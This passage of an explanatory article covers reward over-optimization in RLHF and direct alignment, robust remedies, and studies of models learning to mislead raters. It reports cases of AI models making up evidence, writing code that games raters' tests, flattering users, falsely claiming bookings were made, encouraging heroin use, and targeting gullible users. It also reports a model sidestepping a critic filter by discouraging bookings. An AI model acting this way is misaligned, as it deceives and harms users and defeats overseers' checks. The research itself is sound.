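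The ten models had mostly come from different developers with different data, so the team also trained their own from a Llama model and a Gemma model, using the same comparisons and settings for both. The gap between the two narrowed early in training, then stopped closing about a third of the way through. When the team varied the amount of data, removing most of the difference took roughly 100,000 comparisons. Reward models built on Alibaba's Qwen models still differed from the other two after 100,000. Another pair still differed clearly after more than 630,000, but its training method was designed to preserve some of what the base model had learned.

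A developer could therefore recruit a perfectly balanced panel of raters and still train a policy to favor freedom over love, or the reverse, depending on which base model it downloaded. This preference doesn't come from the raters' comparisons, but optimization amplifies it like any other difference in score. The evidence comes mainly from one-word answers, though, and a leaning towards the word "freedom" might have little effect on a long answer about a care home. Christian and colleagues cite some earlier results that showed the same pattern in slightly longer answers.

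Inherited values could also affect experiments on over-optimization. Aouad and colleagues fitted reward models built on Qwen to labels from a gold model built on Llama, so some of the disagreement between the two may have come from differences between their base models.

### Whether direct alignment escapes

DPO and similar methods have no separate reward model for the policy to exploit, but they over-optimize too. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained policies with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts. They used DPO and two variants with different loss functions, IPO and SLiC, and tried seven values of β for each. GPT-4 judged the summaries against those in the dataset.

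As the KL grew, the share of summaries that GPT-4 preferred rose and then fell, much as the gold score had for Gao and colleagues. Their formula for reinforcement learning also fit these results. When β was low enough to let the policy move far from its starting point, most runs peaked after a quarter of the data and then got worse. The smallest policy deteriorated almost immediately, while the largest held up better and showed little or no over-optimization with IPO.

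In Gao and colleagues' experiments, a larger reward model helped, but a larger policy made little difference. In direct alignment, one network serves as both the policy and the reward model, which may be why a larger policy helps there.

DPO's loss depends only on how the probabilities of the two answers in each comparison change relative to each other. Suppose one rater prefers A to B, another prefers B to A, and nobody has rated answer C. If all three answers start out equally likely, a policy that gives A and B 50% each fits these comparisons no better than one that gives them 1% each and C 98%, because both make A and B equally likely. In a small simulation, Rafailov and colleagues found that all three methods made the answers in the training data less likely and some answers outside it much more likely.

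A version of DPO that corrects for long answers over-optimized as well. Developers also couldn't tell from the training figures when to stop, because how accurately the policy's implied scores predicted the raters' choices was almost unrelated to how good its summaries were. The study used fairly small models and relied on GPT-4 instead of people, so it doesn't show how soon today's largest models would start to deteriorate.

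### What the remedies do

The usual precaution is a KL penalty. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, it had the same effect as stopping early: at any given KL, policies trained with and without the penalty had the same gold score. They caution that this result could depend on their settings. A KL limit also doesn't distinguish harmful changes from harmless ones. A policy can reach the limit through harmless changes of wording, while a small, targeted change can alter its behavior a great deal and add little KL.

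An ensemble of reward models is meant to catch errors that a single one would miss. The developer trains several reward models on the same comparisons and uses their average score, or the average minus a penalty for disagreement. Suppose three reward models score one answer 2, 2 and 2, and another 6, 1 and 0.5. The second answer has the higher average, 2.5, but the penalty would put it behind the first. An ensemble can't correct an error that all its members share. If they are all built on Gemma, they could all be biased towards the word "love". Ensembles that represent disagreement between raters are different, because their members are supposed to reflect different raters.

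A more cautious approach is to assume that the scores are wrong in the worst plausible way. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Wang, Liu and Blanchet, 2026) compares two versions of this approach. Suppose a reward model scores three answers 3, 2 and 0, and the developer allows for up to two points of error in total.

| Answer | Score | Trust the scores | Best worst-case value | Smallest worst-case regret |
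|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 100% | 50% | 75% |
| B | 2 | 0% | 50% | 25% |
| C | 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

If the policy always gives A, its true value could be as low as 1. Splitting evenly between A and B guarantees at least 1.5, because an error in either answer matters only half the time. This is standard robust optimization, which maximizes the worst-case value.

Regret is how far a policy's value falls below that of the best policy under the same true scores. An even split could have a regret of 1.5, because A might really be worth 5 and the split only 3.5. Giving A 75% of the time keeps the regret at 0.75 or less, whatever the error. Minimizing the worst-case regret therefore hedges less and relies more on the reward model's ranking.

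The team tested these methods on a policy with half a billion parameters. They trained it with one reward model and measured its progress with a larger one.

| Method | Highest score from the larger model | KL at that point |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.20 | 27 |
| GRPO | 1.27 | 39 |
| Ensemble, average score | 0.94 | 33 |
| Ensemble, average minus disagreement | 1.00 | 36 |
| Best worst-case value | 0.79 | 33 |
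| Smallest worst-case regret | 1.43 | 32 |

Minimizing regret did best, about 13% ahead of GRPO, the algorithm it modifies. Both ensembles and the standard robust method did worse than no remedy. The methods also peaked at different KLs, so a KL limit that suits PPO would stop GRPO too early.

The table favors methods that reach a high peak in quality, which is useful only if the developer knows when to stop optimizing. A method with a lower peak could still be safer if its quality fell more slowly after the peak. Aouad and colleagues cite earlier work in which ensembles did reduce over-optimization. None of the runs included an explicit KL penalty, so the results don't show whether any of these methods beats a well-chosen penalty. Wang and colleagues were testing their own method and used a stronger reward model to tune it. They prove that minimizing regret does at least as well as the standard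 robust method when the reward model ranks all the answers correctly, but over-optimization is most harmful when the ranking is wrong.

### Fresh ratings

All of these remedies use comparisons the developer already has. New ratings add information about the answers the policy has learned to give. In the earlier example, raters would see the bad answer only once in 1,000 ordinary answers. After best-of-1,000 sampling, it makes up 63% of the answers they see, so a few dozen ratings would expose it, and the next reward model could learn to score it low.

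*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) studies repeated rounds of this online RLHF, again with a larger reward model in place of raters. Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit from their formula. If the developer covers the same total distance d in k equal stages, with a new reward model for each, the gold score rises by

β · d · log k

With the earlier constants, a policy at a KL of 200 has a calculated gold score of 4.9 after four stages, instead of 0.99 after one. The calculation assumes that every new reward model is as good as the first and that the distances add up. It also implies that a developer could raise the score without limit by refitting often enough. That can't be true, and Gao and colleagues say the formula must fail when the stages become too short.

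Repeated rounds may also leave some flaws in place. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that policies and the models that judge them can come to share blind spots as they adapt to each other. Fresh ratings from people should make this less likely than labels from another model would, if the people notice the flaw.

Developers can also use human ratings to detect over-optimization, even if they never train on them. The reward model's score doesn't reveal the problem because it keeps rising during over-optimization. The developer can instead ask raters to compare answers from the current policy with answers from an earlier version. If the current policy wins only 45% of the time, about 800 comparisons would usually be enough to detect the decline. At the prices the Skywork-Reward-V2 team paid, that would cost between $80 and $560, so a developer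 could afford to repeat the check many times during a training run.

An overall win rate can still hide a decline for some people. If a group makes up a fifth of the raters, only about 160 of the 800 comparisons would come from its members, too few to detect the same drop among them. The developer would need to collect about 4,000 comparisons in total or recruit more raters from that group.

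## When the model's answers mislead the raters

Fresh ratings can correct a reward model only if the raters notice what is wrong with the new answers. Training rewards answers that people approve of, so a policy can learn to give wrong answers that people mistake for right ones. Wen, Zhong and colleagues looked for this effect in about 150 hours of human judging (*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, 2024).

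### An experiment with real raters

The researchers chose two tasks for which they already had the correct answers. In the first, from the QuALITY dataset, a model picked one of two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Three to five people working without a time limit had determined the correct answer. In the second, from the APPS benchmark, the model wrote a Python program, which counted as correct only if it passed all the tests for that problem, 34 on average.

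They used PPO to train policies with 7 billion parameters. For the reading questions, they tried two reward models. One was trained to predict people's verdicts on similar answers and arguments. The other was a general model trained on comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' answers to their own prompts. For programming, they had too few human judgments to train a reward model, so they based the reward on how raters check code. Raters in a pilot wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests. This rule agreed with raters' verdicts (correlation 0.59) almost as well as raters agreed with each other (0.63).

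Real raters then judged the models' outputs on 250 questions per task, without knowing whether each came from the model before or after training. For the reading task, 35 people had three minutes per answer and could consult the passage. For programming, ten students had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts.

| Task and reward signal | Change in raters' approval | Raters' verdicts that were wrong | Wrong answers that raters approved |
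|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Training barely changed how often the outputs were correct. With the task-specific reward model, raters ended up wrong more often than if they had guessed by coin toss. Depending on the setting, between 71% and 90% of raters made more errors after the model was trained, so the effect didn't come from a few easily misled people.

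Both the trained and untrained versions of the reading model made up evidence, but raters found the trained version's inventions more convincing. The trained version also defended one answer throughout, while the untrained version sometimes began by defending one answer and finished by defending the other. The trained programming model wrote programs that were harder to read and tended to pass the few tests that a rater wrote. One program passed all four of its rater's tests but only 26.8% of the benchmark's.

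Wen and colleagues also trained models by rewarding only correct answers and programs that passed every test. On 160 of the questions, the outputs became more accurate, and raters' approval of wrong ones rose much less than under the imperfect rewards. Raters often found explanations from the reading model trained this way unconvincing and said they were unsure. Reinforcement learning therefore doesn't have to make answers more misleading, but developers can use this remedy only where they already have a reliable way to check answers.

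### What the critics found in the code

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'* (ICLR Blogposts), Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the experiment's code and found that the reward models for the reading task received the question, the two possible answers and the argument, but not the passage. The models could therefore reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it against the passage.

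The policy didn't receive much of the passage either, because passages averaged about 5,000 tokens and the code cut them off after a few hundred. The critics used GPT-4o to check the shortened passages, and it classified 86% to 88% of them as missing information needed to answer the question. When the critics ran the original code themselves, the trained policy chose the same letter about 98% of the time.

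Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with the general reward model. They supplied the full passages, replaced Llama 2 with the newer Llama 3.1, and let the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed near 50%. When they shortened the passages again and kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. The original result therefore depended partly on the older model or how the researchers prompted it, as well as on the missing text.

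The critics reran only one of the three settings and didn't repeat the human study. In the programming task, the experiment's code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited solutions to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense programs. In a version of their critique on the forum LessWrong, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, the critics say they would be somewhat surprised if these flaws explained most of the programming result.

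In a reply included in the same post, Wen and colleagues say that common training software also shortens prompts, and that withholding the passage imitates a rater who has no time to read it. The critics object that the original paper mentioned neither choice and presented its setup as standard practice.

The critique seriously weakens the claim that ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead people, but the raters still approved more wrong answers after training, even though they had the passage. A policy that can't find the right answer can raise its reward only by arguing more convincingly, and something similar could happen whenever raters judge answers to questions that are too hard for the model.

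### Why more raters don't help

If eleven raters are each right 70% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right 92% of the time. If a persuasive answer cuts each rater's accuracy to 40%, the majority is right only 25% of the time. With 101 such raters, the majority is right about 2% of the time.

On the reading task with the task-specific reward model, the individual accuracy of Wen and colleagues' raters fell from 57.1% to 41.5%. If the raters had voted in groups of eleven and every question had been equally hard, the majority's accuracy would have fallen from 69% to 28%.

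A large, varied panel is therefore good for finding out what people want, but not necessarily whether an answer is correct. The usual quality checks wouldn't reveal the raters' mistake either, because raters persuaded by the same misleading argument agree with each other, and each may give the same verdict if asked again.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then one of ChatGPT's main models. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions. Late on April 27, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and the next day it began restoring the previous version.

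OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models on several reward signals at once, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. One update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that the update's changes, including this one, together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter users and agree with them even when they are wrong.

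A new signal can do this even if the old one stays the same. Suppose the primary signal scores an honest answer 0.2 points above a flattering one, and the thumbs signal scores the flattering one 0.3 points higher. If thumbs count for 10% of the total, the honest answer leads by 0.15. If they count for half, the flattering answer leads by 0.05, and at β = 0.02 the exact solution of the training objective multiplies its odds against the honest answer by about 12. OpenAI hasn't published the real weights.

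The update did well in OpenAI's automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but they were more worried about its tone and style than about sycophancy, and no test required for release measured sycophancy directly. OpenAI released the update because the users liked it, and later called this the wrong decision. The user trial relied on measures such as thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and side-by-side preferences, so an answer that won approval by flattery could do well in both training and testing.

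OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process, allow behavior problems to block a launch even when user trials look good, give more weight to hands-on testing, and sometimes let volunteers try a model before release. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction.

The case suggests that users' clicks are risky as a reward unless a more carefully built signal balances them, but it can't show that the clicks caused the problem. The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, and OpenAI's early assessment was that each change may have contributed. The company published no comparison with a version that left out only the thumbs signal. It also didn't say how it built the primary signal, so we can't tell whether a reward model fitted to contractors'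 comparisons would have limited sycophancy.

### Users who are easy to sway

Researchers can isolate the effect of user approval in a simulation. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025) started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a safety-trained model, and had other language models play its users. In each round, they collected conversations, labeled the best-rated good and the worst-rated bad, and trained the Llama model on those labels with KTO.

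Harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds. The trained model told a chef recovering from addiction that a small dose of heroin would help him cook for a food critic. When a booking system returned an error that users couldn't see, the model told them it had made the reservation. It also endorsed political violence to a user who seemed to favor it.

In these runs, every simulated user rewarded such answers. The researchers then repeated the therapy-style conversations with only 2% of users rewarding such answers. The model learned to encourage harmful behavior in that 2% while giving the others sensible advice. It could tell the two groups apart because its stored notes about each user described traits such as being gullible or independent.

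A small group can have this effect because the policy can give different answers to different people. Suppose harmful encouragement raises a susceptible user's rating by 0.5 and lowers anyone else's by 0.5. Giving it to everyone would lower the average rating by 0.48, but giving it only to the susceptible 2% would raise the average by 0.01. In conversations with those users, the gain is 0.5, which is easily enough to change the model's answers to them.

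Public benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference between the original model and the one trained with a group of users of whom 2% were susceptible. Such benchmarks mostly lack the personal cues that trigger the behavior, so a developer would have to inspect conversations like those used in training to find it.

Williams and colleagues point out that annotators are harder to exploit in this way, because a model usually has no information about the person who will rate its answer. It can learn tricks that work on most annotators, but it can't adapt them to one person's weaknesses. Training on contractors' ratings, or with a pooled reward model fitted to them, therefore has an advantage over training on users' clicks. A personal reward model loses some of that advantage.

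The simulated users liked what the researchers' prompts told them to like, so the experiment doesn't show how many real people would reward such answers. Stored notes that describe someone as gullible are also an unusually clear clue that they are susceptible. In follow-up tests where half the users were susceptible, the model also learned to target them from subtler clues, although it sometimes had more trouble telling them apart from the other users.

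### Where sycophancy comes from

If raters prefer answers that agree with the user, a reward model can learn to favor agreement, and optimization can amplify it. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when this happens. For a user who states a false belief, the exact solution of the training objective gives

new odds of agreeing = old odds × (average of e^(r/β) over agreeing answers) / (average of e^(r/β) over correcting answers)

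Both averages are over answers from the starting policy. Suppose the starting policy agrees with the false belief 30% of the time, and every agreeing answer scores 0.05 points more than every correction. At β = 0.02, the trained policy agrees 84% of the time. If the starting policy agreed only 1% of the time, the trained one would agree 11% of the time, so a model that already corrects the belief almost every time changes less.

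Most raters can prefer an agreeing answer to most corrections, and the reward model can still give corrections a higher average score. Suppose the agreeing answer wins 55% of the votes against each of nine corrections but only 1% against a tenth, which explains the error unusually well. Under Bradley–Terry, the agreeing answer scores 0.2 points above each of the nine and 4.6 points below the tenth, so the corrections average about 0.28 points more than the agreeing answer. Including some excellent corrections in the pool could therefore help.

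To see how often reward models favor agreement, the researchers took factual questions and added a user's mistaken belief to each. They generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them all with public reward models. The agreeing answers scored higher on average on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts. As n grew, best-of-n sampling chose more sycophantic answers on those prompts and less sycophantic ones on the rest. Optimizing against a reward model therefore doesn't always increase sycophancy.

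Shapira and colleagues also suggest that sycophancy will be worse when the person who wrote the prompt rates the answers. Someone who believes a myth about vaccines is likely to prefer an answer that repeats it, while an independent rater may not share the belief. If they are right, this would be another reason to prefer contractors' ratings to users' clicks, but they present the idea as a conjecture and don't test it.

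Other evidence suggests that much of the sycophancy is present before models are trained on raters' preferences. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three open models whose developers had released a copy from each stage of training. The table shows how often each model behaved sycophantically after fine-tuning on example answers, and again after preference training with DPO or a similar method.

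| Sycophantic behavior | SmolLM3 3B | OLMo 3 7B | Tülu 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abandons a correct answer when the user objects | 53.4% → 48.0% | 60.5% → 63.8% | 50.9% → 45.1% |
| Sides with the user's stated opinion | 91.8% → 91.8% | 79.6% → 81.8% | 84.8% → 92.0% |
| Protects the user's self-image when giving advice | 76.6% → 74.2% | 83.9% → 87.9% | 74.5% → 73.7% |

Preference training raised the rate in four of the nine cases, by an average of 4.2 points, but the average change across all nine was about 0.3 points. Yang and colleagues conclude that pretraining and the example answers are the main sources, so developers' choice of data is more responsible than raters' preferences.

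The study covers fairly small models and direct alignment on stored comparisons. It doesn't test what happens when a developer optimizes hard against a reward model, or keeps retraining on users' clicks, as Williams and colleagues did. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) also notes conflicting evidence about earlier stages. One team found sycophancy in models that had only been pretrained, but a later test on OpenAI's base models didn't reproduce the finding.

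A developer can also cause sycophancy through the personality it chooses for the model. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), training for warmth raised the rate of wrong answers by 7.6 percentage points on ordinary prompts and by 11.0 points on prompts where the user stated a belief. Careful raters can't prevent this if the developer instructs them in its guidelines to reward warmth.

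### Helping raters judge better

More time should help with the reading task. A passage of 5,000 tokens is about 3,750 words and takes around 15 minutes to read, but Wen and colleagues' raters had three minutes. At $50 an hour, allowing 15 minutes would raise the cost of a verdict from $2.50 to $12.50. The people who settled the correct answers had no time limit, which suggests that careful readers can usually find the correct answer. But no raters in the study had unlimited time with the trained model's arguments, so we don't know how much of the error would disappear.

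Choosing better raters may help less than it seems. The programming raters were experienced in Python, and the researchers had kept only ten of the 20 they first hired, dropping those who cheated or were careless. Nine of the ten still made more mistakes after the model was trained, even though they spent slightly longer on each program and wrote slightly more tests. But the raters were students, and Wen and colleagues didn't compare them with professional programmers.

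A second model could write a critique of each answer for the rater to check. This should work well against invented quotations, because the critic can point to a quotation and the rater can search the passage for it. An aid doesn't have to make raters very accurate to be useful. If critiques raised each rater's accuracy from 40% to 60%, the majority of eleven would be right 75% of the time instead of 25%. Wen and colleagues list critiques, debates between models and automatically written tests as possible aids, but tried none of them. They also warn that most studies of such aids haven't tested them on subtle, misleading errors.

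A critic model can also miss harmful behavior. Williams and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This stopped the booking model from falsely claiming to have made reservations, but the model learned to discourage people from booking. When the booking system failed for someone who wanted a film festival pass, the model suggested that reading so many subtitles might be tiring. Adding ordinary safety data also worked poorly. Even when this data made up as much as 75% of the training set, the therapy model stayed harmful, while its benchmark scores improved.

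Developers could also look for signs of deception inside the model. Wen and colleagues tried a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity. The probe had almost perfectly detected flawed code from a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write such code, but it did little better than guessing on wrong programs from Wen and colleagues' own model.

To prevent training from increasing sycophancy, Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward of answers that agree with a false belief. In the example where agreement rose from 30% to 84%, a penalty of 0.05 points would bring it back to 30%. They prove that the smallest penalty that prevents the increase changes the trained policy less than any other way of preventing it. A developer needs a reliable detector of agreement to apply the penalty, and a policy might learn to agree in ways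 the detector misses.

Asking for ratings after the outcome is known would catch some deceptions that no rater could detect at the time. A diner who believes he has a reservation may give a thumbs-up, then change his mind when the restaurant turns him away. *RLHS* (2025) proposes simulating the outcome so the developer doesn't have to wait for it, although the ratings then depend on how realistic the simulation is.

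Even a delayed rating can come before the outcome is clear. In one of Williams and colleagues' conversations, a transplant patient asked whether to skip a dose of the drug that prevents organ rejection. The model encouraged it, and the patient came back delighted at how free the day had felt. A rating at that point would reward the advice, because any damage to the organ would take longer to appear. The woman deciding about her mother's care home may not know for a year how her choice turned out, and she will never know how the other choice would have gone.
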